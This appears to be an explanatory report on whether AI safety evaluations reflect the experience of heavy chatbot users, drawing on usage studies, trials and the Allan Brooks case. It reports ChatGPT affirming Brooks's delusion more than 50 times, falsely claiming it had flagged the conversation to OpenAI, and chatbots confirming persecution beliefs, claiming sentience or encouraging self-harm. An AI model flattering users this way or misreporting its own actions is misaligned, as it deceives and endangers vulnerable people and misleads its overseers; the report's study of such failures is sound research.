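# Do AI safety evaluations represent the heaviest users?

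## How chatbots are safety-tested and how their heaviest users use them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which write a response to whatever text they receive. Before releasing a new model, a company runs safety evaluations, in which it gives the model a set of test inputs and applies a rule to decide which responses are harmful. Companies publish some of the results, and both they and regulators rely on them. A typical test input is short, as is much ordinary use, but a small share of people talk to the same models for hours a day over weeks or months. Some of the best-documented cases of psychological harm come from that group, so researchers and former company staff have questioned how much these evaluations reveal about the heaviest users.

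### The Brooks transcript

One such case is unusually well documented. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He had developed the idea in conversation with ChatGPT. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, puts the exchanges at 300 hours over 21 days, which is more than 14 hours a day. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the discovery was real. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he gave up the belief after about three weeks with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

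Steven Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler had worked for about four years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, much of it on safety. The transcripts run to more than a million words. A standard test item is one prompt and one response. If an item totals 500 words, Brooks's exchanges were as long as two thousand items. Each message to Brooks also built on the ones before it, unlike the items in a test set, which are unrelated.

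Near the end, when Brooks had realised what was going on, he told ChatGPT to report the matter to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and a few hours later that it had submitted several critical flags. It could do neither, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

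Adler also ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers, automated tools that label messages by type, over parts of the transcripts. OpenAI had published the code, *emoclassifiers* (2025), in March 2025, two months before the episode, as part of research with the MIT Media Lab on ChatGPT users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). Adler said that "the concerning signs were there" (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

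These percentages show that a tool OpenAI already had could detect the pattern. They are weaker evidence that the tool would have singled Brooks out, because neither Zeff nor Landymore gives comparable figures for ordinary conversations, and a model prone to flattery may agree with nearly everyone. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", and Zeff adds that the company had never committed to using them in practice. OpenAI replied to Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun to encourage breaks during long sessions.

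The length of the tests may also be irrelevant in this case. In a separate essay, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler concluded that OpenAI had failed to catch its model's sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, because it "hadn't run the right tests". A few hundred single prompts aimed at flattery might have exposed that habit. The Brooks transcripts alone can't show whether OpenAI's tests were too short or were designed to detect other problems.

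### What a safety evaluation consists of

An evaluation gives a model a set of inputs and applies a scoring rule to each response. The failure rate is the share of scored responses that break the rule. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, for example, describes giving each model a standard set of prompts about disallowed content and a harder "challenge" set, then scoring the responses with a program called an autograder. One of the two main metrics, "not_unsafe", measures whether a response is free of unsafe content.

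The scorer is often a language model, known as a model judge, and its verdicts depend on settings that people choose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used one to label the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The judge scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a description, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. The researchers set the threshold for a match at seven for most descriptions and nine for the most serious. They compared the judge's labels with their own on 560 messages. Agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 among the human annotators.

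Failure rates also vary considerably with the choice of inputs. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a test on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, quoted in the blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. Automated scoring found that a new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version, so the failure rate fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%. Human experts who judged the new model on challenging conversations found only 39% fewer undesired responses, though they compared it with an older model, GPT-4o. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* suggests that the rise from 27% to 92% partly reflects a model fitted to the test.

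Even when scored perfectly, a failure rate measures how often a chatbot responds badly, not how much it harms people. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who talks to a chatbot every day for months. Every response could pass a standard evaluation while the student slowly comes to depend on the chatbot for decisions and comfort.

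### Turns, sessions and memory

A turn is one message, from the user or from the model. A conversation is one thread of turns that the model can refer back to, and one person may have many conversations. A language model does not by itself retain anything between responses, so each time the user writes, the product sends the model the earlier turns along with the new one. The context window is the most text that the model can process at once. A test with a single prompt includes no earlier turns, whereas the input for the hundredth message of a thread includes the ninety-nine before it, about half of them written by the model, as long as they fit in the context window.

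A session is one continuous period of use. Someone who stops at midnight and returns to the same conversation the next morning has started a new session. Memory is information about a user that the product stores and supplies to the model in later conversations. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* says that Claude's memory feature updates its notes every night, removes anything that came from chats the user has deleted, and lets the user read and edit the rest. Some people carry material over by hand. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues had a chatbot write a text meant to preserve its personality, then pasted that text into conversation after conversation.

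### Four ways a test can differ from heavy use

Safety tests involve far fewer messages than the heaviest users exchange with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, conclude that most safety evaluations score individual responses to prompts that researchers have written. Some tests are longer. McGill University describes one in which researchers fed delusional ideas to eight models, in sixteen scenarios of twelve turns each. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contained 391,562 messages across 19 people, or about 20,600 per person.

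In a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist argue that a chatbot may respond well to a first mention of suicide but give way as the user pushes back over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. Their claim that current AI safety teams do not test for this is too sweeping, because Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports both single-turn and multi-turn results in its 2026 system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn testing. However, "multi-turn" covers any conversation of two or more exchanges.

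The number of sessions is separate from the length of a test, since a long test can still take place in a single session. Brooks came back day after day for three weeks, bringing whatever had happened to him in between. Tests and real use also differ in stored memory. A test usually starts with none, whereas a product that has kept notes on someone for months gives the model those notes before the person types anything.

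Tests also differ in who writes the user's side of the conversation. It may be a researcher, a paid crowdworker, a real user whose conversation the company has kept, or another language model playing a person. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports results on challenging requests from real traffic and from human red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad responses. But Ibrahim and colleagues observe that evaluations over several turns often assume malicious intent, and Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes updating part of its multi-turn suite to keep up with "adversarial behaviors". Brooks had no such intent and kept asking whether the idea was true. Jared Moore, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, sees a general mismatch between how people use these systems and what developers trained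 them to be.

### The argument that tests understate severe harm

Critics of current testing combine these observations into an argument with three premises:

1. Severe harm concentrates among heavy users.
2. Models behave worse under the conditions of heavy use.
3. Published tests under-sample those conditions.

Therefore test results understate severe harm.

Severe harm here means death, injury, a psychiatric emergency or a comparable loss, to the user or someone else. A heavy user is someone in the top share of users, by a stated measure of use (time, messages or active days) and a stated cut-off. A vulnerable user is at higher risk for a reason other than heavy use, such as illness or crisis. One person can be both, and this overlap causes much of the difficulty with premise 1.

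A little algebra separates the work that the premises do. Let *h* be the share of a released model's responses that occur under heavy-use conditions, and *t* the share of such responses in the test. Let *H* be the failure rate under those conditions and *L* the failure rate elsewhere. The true overall failure rate is *hH* + (1 − *h*)*L*, and the test measures *tH* + (1 − *t*)*L*. The first minus the second is

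(*h* − *t*) × (*H* − *L*).

The first bracket is positive by premise 3, and the second by premise 2. If either bracket is zero, the test gives the right failure rate. Suppose a fifth of responses fall under heavy use, the test includes none of them, and the failure rate is 3% under heavy use and 1% otherwise. The true rate is then 1.4%, but the test gives 1%. This error is modest, but it matters more because, by premise 1, the worst consequences occur under heavy use, which the test left out.

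Premise 1 could hold even if premise 2 were false. Suppose each of a model's responses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a dangerous failure, however long the conversation has run. Someone who receives 100 responses has about a 1% chance of encountering at least one such failure, while someone who receives 10,000, roughly the average in the logs of Moore and colleagues if the chatbot wrote half the messages, has a 63% chance. A test could measure the failure rate per response exactly and still mislead heavy users about their own risk, so the meaning of "understate" depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or people.

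To support premise 1, a study would have to compare the rate of severe harm among heavy users with the rate among everyone else. Collections of cases don't allow this comparison. All 19 of Moore and colleagues' participants reported harm, so their logs show what harmful use looks like but not how many people use chatbots as much without being harmed. The study would also have to separate heavy use from vulnerability and find out which came first, since a person sliding into a crisis may talk to a chatbot more because of it. Dohnány et al. propose that the influence runs both ways, with a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases reinforcing each other over extended interaction. Their simulations show that such a loop is possible, but they can't be used to measure how often it occurs.

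Testing premise 2 calls for something closer to an experiment, in which the model, request and scoring rule stay the same and only the preceding history or stored memory changes. Developers have already conceded part of the premise. Nolan reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long chats, and Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) cites Amanda Askell of Anthropic on how hard it can be for a chatbot in a long conversation to recognise that it has drifted into absurdity. Neither statement gives the size of the effect or the length at which it sets in. Logs can mislead about the effect of length. Moore and colleagues found that claims of sentience by the chatbot were much more common in longer conversations, but they note that such messages might prolong a conversation as well as result from its length.

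Establishing Premise 3 requires breaking down both the test distribution (the mix of inputs in published evaluations) and the deployment distribution (the mix that a released model receives) by length, sessions, memory and authorship. Companies may run tests that they do not report, so published evaluations may not show everything they test.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion could be wrong for a particular test. Test sets often deliberately over-sample difficult requests, as OpenAI's thousand mental-health conversations did. This raises the measured failure rate, while the lack of long conversations lowers it. Testing the model alone also leaves out protections that the product adds. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the site's safety instructions to the model improved the results.

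## Heavy use, counted by message, conversation and person

Whether severe harm concentrates among heavy users depends on how researchers define heavy use. They have measured use in hours, messages, active days and length of conversation, and someone near the top on one measure can be typical on another.

### Four measures of heavy use

Take three invented users over six months. An office worker asks a chatbot five quick questions every working day. A second person talks to it for ten hours a day in a single conversation, then stops after two weeks. A third, who likes short stories, requests 100 of them a day for 60 days and starts a new conversation for each. Assuming two minutes per question, 20 messages per hour of talk and one minute per story, their totals are:

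| User | Hours | Messages sent | Active days | Messages sent in longest conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 22 | 650 | 130 | 5 |
| Two-week talker | 140 | 2,800 | 14 | 2,800 |
| Story reader | 100 | 6,000 | 60 | 1 |

The office worker is the heaviest user by active days, and the story reader is the heaviest by messages. The two-week talker, whose pattern is closest to Allan Brooks's, ranks first by hours and conversation length but last by active days.

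Real studies have the same problem. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sorted users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot by the number of days they used it during six months of 2024. The low group used it on 1 to 10 days, the middle group on 11 to 25 and the high group on 26 or more, so someone could be in the high group by using it about one day a week. If Brooks had used ChatGPT only during his 21-day episode, he would have been in the middle group, despite spending 300 hours on it.

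The usual source for message counts is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. This is a mean, so a small number of very heavy users can pull it well above what most people send.

Hours are harder to measure, because a log records when someone sends a message but not how long they spend reading the reply. Researchers have to decide how long a gap in activity has to be to end a session. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of households' web traffic, uses a gap of one hour and checks the results with gaps of 30 minutes and five hours. The choice had little effect on the study's results about how often ChatGPT sends people to other websites, but it can greatly change the measured hours of use. Someone who writes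 every 45 minutes from 9:00 to 16:30 has one session of seven and a half hours under the one-hour rule and eleven very brief sessions under the 30-minute rule.

Ignoring gaps altogether is worse. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that the average conversation lasted 16.6 hours but contained only six exchanges (a user's message and the response to it). That is almost three hours per exchange, so the duration must include long periods when nobody was using the conversation.

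Most conversations are short and a few are very long. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of three exchanges and a mean of 7.5 for ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats. For Gemini, the median is also three, but the mean is 11.2.

The measures overlap. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users who were active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. But the overlap can be weak. Karnam and colleagues required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants averaged about 2,750 exchanges over 714 days, or 27 a week, almost exactly the ChatGPT average. The comparison is rough, since the ChatGPT average covers only people active in a given week and the participants' average includes their idle weeks, but it shows that a long history with a chatbot is not the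 same as intense use.

### Coding agents and other automated use

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task on its own, writing code, running it and reading the results. One instruction can start a run of hundreds of steps. Such a run may be among the heaviest uses of a model by length, even though the user sent only one message and may read only the final summary.

Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025. They suggest that programming had moved to code editors, autonomous agents such as OpenAI's Codex, and the API, which other software uses to call a model. Their counts cover only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so the average of 26 messages a week excludes API use.

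Agent runs need to be treated separately from conversations with people because the harms differ. A long agent run may damage files or systems, but delusions and emotional dependence can develop only in a person who reads the responses. A study that defined heavy use by conversation length and included agent runs could end up mostly describing software projects.

Automated use also distorts public chat logs. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built the best known of these, WildChat, by offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes late in the dataset, made up of prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation. They concluded that much of this traffic resembled API use and restricted their main analysis to conversations before September 2024.

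### How companies study chats without reading them

Companies hold far better records than any public log, but privacy rules limit what their researchers may look at. The researchers usually have a language model read the messages instead. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, software removed personal details from each message, then a model assigned the message to a category, following written instructions. The researchers saw only the categories. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each and weighted the results to match ChatGPT's total traffic. Since nobody could read the ChatGPT messages, they checked the classifiers against human labels on WildChat conversations.

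This method suits questions about what people use chatbots for, but is less suited to finding a slow decline. The classifier processed each message with the ten before it, which is enough to tell that someone is asking about cooking, but not that a belief has grown over 500 turns. The sample also left out people who had opted out of having their chats used for training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. Some of the most serious cases may be in those groups.

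Researchers must also choose whether to link conversations to accounts. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples of messages from about 130,000 users. In the first, each user's share was proportional to the number of messages they sent, while in the second, no user contributed more than six messages. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a week therefore has a thousand times the weight of someone who sends one in the first sample, but at most six times the weight in the second. The first sample describes ChatGPT's traffic, and the second comes closer to describing its users. Because one person can have several accounts, counting accounts is still not quite the same as counting people.

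### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has applied a similar method to possible harms, counting by conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values.

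A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described the behaviour in them. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could read about common patterns without reading anyone's chat.

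Severe potential for reality distortion, in which Claude confirms a delusional belief or makes up information, appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. In one cluster, Claude answered users' claims of surveillance and persecution with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

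A conversation with the potential for harm may not have caused any. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what happened next.

The severe rates are also sensitive to errors by the model judge. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. When the estimated rate is only 0.076%, a few such errors per 10,000 conversations could raise it substantially. The initial filter probably lowered the estimate slightly, since it missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

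In a separate set of chats that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A company that relied on user ratings to find such chats would therefore tend to miss them, and training a model on those ratings might encourage them.

Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, which is the study's most important limitation for the question of heavy use. The roughly 1,140 severe conversations could have come from 1,140 people or from a much smaller group who returned every day. Counting by conversation also treats heavy users unevenly, because someone who starts 50 conversations in a week has 50 chances to enter the sample, while someone who spends the week in one thread has only one.

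The researchers rated reliance and attachment only from what a person wrote in a single conversation. One cluster describes people who consulted Claude compulsively over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. Someone who used Claude just as much, but across many conversations and without mentioning it, could have received a rating of "none". The clusters also can't show that long conversations are riskier, because they describe only conversations the judge picked, and a longer transcript has more places to find something severe.

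### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimates for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. An estimated 0.15% of users have conversations that contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The three groups overlap. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people.

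Since these people are 0.07% of users but their flagged messages are only 0.01% of messages, it is tempting to conclude that they use ChatGPT less than average. The arithmetic does not support this. Let *N* be the number of weekly users and *m* the average number of messages each sends. The number of flagged messages is 0.01% × *N* × *m*, and the number of flagged users is 0.07% × *N*. Dividing the first by the second gives

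flagged messages per flagged user = *m* / 7.

At 26 messages a week, this is about four messages. For emotional attachment, the ratio is one fifth, or about five messages. Both published rates are rounded, so the first ratio could be from about a fifteenth to a quarter, or two to six messages a week.

The calculation gives the number of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, but not how many other messages the same people sent. If half of a flagged person's messages showed such signs, four flagged messages a week would mean eight in total, which is light use. If only 2% did, the total would be nearly 200 a week, more than seven times the average. The published rates are consistent with both, so they do not show whether the people flagged are heavy users.

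The same division would mislead for suicide, where it gives a ratio of one third, because the two figures count different things. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, including implicit ones, while its figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish the total number of messages that flagged users send. It can link messages to accounts, and it compared power users with other users in its research with the MIT Media Lab.

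Even those totals would need careful interpretation, because classifiers make mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Heavy users are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flagged message is enough to flag a user. Someone who sends 26 messages in a week has a 0.026% chance of a false flag, but someone who sends 2,000 has a 2% chance. Heavy users would then be over-represented among the people flagged even if they were no more likely to be ill. Across all users, this error rate alone could account for up to about a third of the 0.07%.

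The figure of 26 messages is also out of date. ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a September report from a Russian news agency, gives OpenAI's count of weekly users as 1.2 billion. But Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a company's running list of usage figures, still has 2.5 billion messages a day as OpenAI's latest official total, about the same as in mid-2025. Dividing that older total by the newer user count gives about 15 messages per user a week, but the apparent fall comes only from mixing dates.

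The true average could have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start, but hundreds of millions of newer users may have started out sending fewer. The average doesn't affect the ratio of one seventh, but it does affect the number of flagged messages, which would be about six if the average were 40 messages a week.

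### What public and donated logs reveal

Outside researchers can read all of WildChat, but it is a poor record of individual people. It has no accounts, so researchers treat each scrambled internet address as a user. Someone who chats at home, at work and in a café may be counted as three light users, while people sharing an office network may be counted as one very heavy user. By this count, Karnam and colleagues found 2.6 million users, of whom nearly 95% had only one conversation. Only 837 met their threshold of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

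Cleaning the data can remove the heaviest users. To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses with more than 161 conversations, along with those that appeared in too many places or languages. This removed fewer than 0.2% of addresses but about a fifth of all conversations. The average donor in the study by Karnam and colleagues had 461 conversations, so the same filter would have excluded many of them.

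For Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson could identify users by their logins and cookies. They sampled about 250 people at each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, so that the rare heavy users were as well represented as light ones. The most active group leaned towards work and writing. Programming made up 8.9% of its conversations, compared with 5.1% in the least active group, and small talk made up 1.5%, compared with 2.4%. At least by active days, the typical heavy user of Copilot in 2024 was not seeking company. These habits were present from early on and changed little over time.

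The pattern by active days largely disappears in WildChat. People active on two or more days used it more intensively than those active on one, but Hicke and Tomlinson found no steady rise after that, perhaps because IP addresses identify people poorly. WildChat's overall mix of tasks was closer to that of the most active Copilot users than to that of the least active. WildChat thus contains a lot of the kind of use typical of heavy users, but few reliable histories of individuals.

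A few prolific people can also dominate the totals. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34% of 573,453 English-language WildChat conversations involved requests for fiction. Two percent of the users who requested fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. One user had more than 30 similar conversations about the same character, a news editor called Meredith Lexington. When the researchers took only one conversation per user, which gives each person equal weight, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

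This matters for anyone who uses WildChat to study unsafe conversations. Automated moderation tools had labelled 94,870 of the English conversations as toxic, and Gupta and colleagues counted about 71% of those as fiction. A sample of toxic conversations from WildChat would therefore consist mostly of stories and role-play, possibly from a small group of enthusiasts, and would provide little evidence about people in distress.

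Donated chat histories solve the problem of identifying users. People in Europe have a legal right to obtain the data a company holds on them, and Karnam and colleagues paid participants, half of them in the United States, to request their ChatGPT records and donate them. The donors had about as many conversations as an equal number of WildChat's most active users but two and a half times as many exchanges, a difference that counting only conversations would have missed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, draws on complete exports from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations in which they expressed themselves, rather than seeking information or delegating a task, rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country.

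With such records, researchers can follow one person across hundreds of conversations and apply all four measures of heavy use. But the groups of donors are small. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 300 donors would contain on average 0.2 such people that week, and a group of 1,252 would contain about one. People in crisis may also be less willing to donate their chats.

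## Whether severe harm concentrates among heavy users

Researchers have not yet compared rates of severe harm among heavy users and everyone else, which is the comparison needed to test the first premise. Some have measured milder outcomes, such as loneliness and dependence, in people whose amount of use they knew. Others have started with people who suffered serious harm and looked back at how they had used a chatbot.

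### Power users of ChatGPT's voice mode

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two linked studies of milder outcomes by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The first used real traffic from Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. Each day the researchers took the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added them to a group of "power users". Anyone who joined the group stayed in it, so one very busy day was enough to qualify. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users.

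The researchers then ran the automated classifiers that Adler later tried on the Brooks transcripts. These look for "affective cues", such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. Longer conversations could explain part of the gap. Survey answers from 4,076 people differed only slightly between the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

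The researchers took the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English and ranked them by the share of their conversations that contained a given cue. For most cues, the majority of these users almost never produced the cue. Among the tenth of users with the highest shares, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few users they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The top tenth here is ranked by rate of cues rather than by amount of use. Everyone ranked had been a heavy user, measured by voice messages, on at least one day. If anything, the result counts against using volume alone as a marker of risk, because most power users showed hardly any emotional involvement. Their rates of cues mostly stayed level or fell over the three-month study. A small number of people showed a steady rise, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives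 had caused it.

### The 28-day trial

The second study was a randomised trial with 2,539 recruits, of whom 981 completed it. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of task (personal conversation, practical topics, or whatever the participant liked). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it for longer. Questionnaires near the start and at the end measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

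On average, participants finished the month less lonely but socialising less. When the researchers sorted them into tenths by total time with ChatGPT, the top tenths showed statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use. The most common condition in the highest tenth was the engaging voice with no set task. Among participants who could choose their own topics, small talk took up a larger share of conversations as use increased, the reverse of what Hicke and Tomlinson found for Copilot.

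The trial randomised the version of ChatGPT and the task, but participants decided how long to talk. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the link between longer use and worse outcomes therefore doesn't establish that the extra use caused them. The same paper notes that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on the measured outcomes in the updated report of the trial.

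The heaviest users in the trial were also light users compared with Brooks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports average use of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of under 28 minutes. At that rate, the heaviest participant spent about 13 hours with ChatGPT over the month, less than Brooks spent in an average day. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether socialising would have fallen anyway. A lower score on a questionnaire about socialising is also much less severe than a death or a psychiatric emergency.

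### Later trials and year-long surveys

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely by adjusting the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an open language model, to increase or reduce its attempts to form a relationship with the user. 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and keener on AI companionship in future. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

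About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that a warmer version produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used it.

The same team gave a separate group of 1,506 people a single conversation. A month later, they were about half as likely as people in the longer trial to accept an offer to say goodbye to the chatbot. This comparison is close to an experiment on the amount of use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Even the longer trial added up to only about two or three hours of conversation.

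Surveys that last longer reach more committed users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Initial intensity of use had no direct link to well-being a year later, after the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later use. But people who began as intense users tended to remain so, and those who were still intense users spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being. Through this continued use, each standard deviation of initial intensity was associated with a drop in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations, a small indirect link. The second survey measured later use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness could have led to the use or the isolation.

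Another year-long survey, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), found that neither amount of use nor problematic use was linked to reporting a mental health condition at follow-up. This is weak evidence of safety because only 25 people newly reported a condition, participants answered a single question about it, and the final group had fewer heavy users and fewer people with existing conditions than the original group.

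All these studies are too small to detect severe harm. If one participant in 10,000 had a severe outcome during a study, the expected number of cases would be 0.2 in the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues and 0.02 in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which had 183 participants. Researchers would need 100,000 participants to expect ten cases. Ethics boards are also unlikely to let them assign people to talk to a chatbot for 14 hours a day.

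### People who came to serious harm

The study by Moore and colleagues starts with cases of harm, using chat logs from 19 people. It used a model to check each message for 28 kinds of behaviour by users and chatbots. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point, and for more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

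The researchers also checked by hand every message the judge had labelled as suicidal, and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

These logs, later used as material for a test called DelusionEval, have no comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Two people supplied 48% of the messages, so any percentage of all messages depends heavily on them.

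Not all of the 19 people were heavy users by message count. One log contains 121,415 messages over 583 days. If half were the user's own, this person sent about 730 a week, 28 times the ChatGPT average of 26. Another log contains 5,677 messages over 882 days, or about 22 a week on the same assumption, slightly below the average. That person may have had a few intense weeks between long gaps, and may not have shared every conversation. Still, a cut-off based on total messages would classify someone who reported serious harm as an ordinary user.

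Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed a larger collection of 185 reports that came through the Human Line Project, a support group that also helped Moore and colleagues find participants. About half the reports were from the people affected, and most of the rest were from relatives and partners. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and four reports described a suicide. Intensive use came up in 42 reports (22.7%) and a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4%.

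The figure for intensive use is hard to interpret. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask how much the person used the chatbot, so the raters could count only people whose accounts mentioned intensive use, which would make the figure too low. But families may also be more likely to look for a support group when someone spends much of the day using a chatbot, which would make it too high.

The best-documented deaths involve long use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and exchanged more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. But long conversations also leave more evidence for families, lawyers and journalists to find. If someone died after a single bad answer, there might be little to connect the death with a chatbot.

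### Which way the influence runs

If heavy users have a much higher rate of severe harm, heavy use may be the cause, for example by displacing sleep and contact with other people. Distress may instead lead people to use AI heavily, or each may increase the other, as Dohnány et al. propose.

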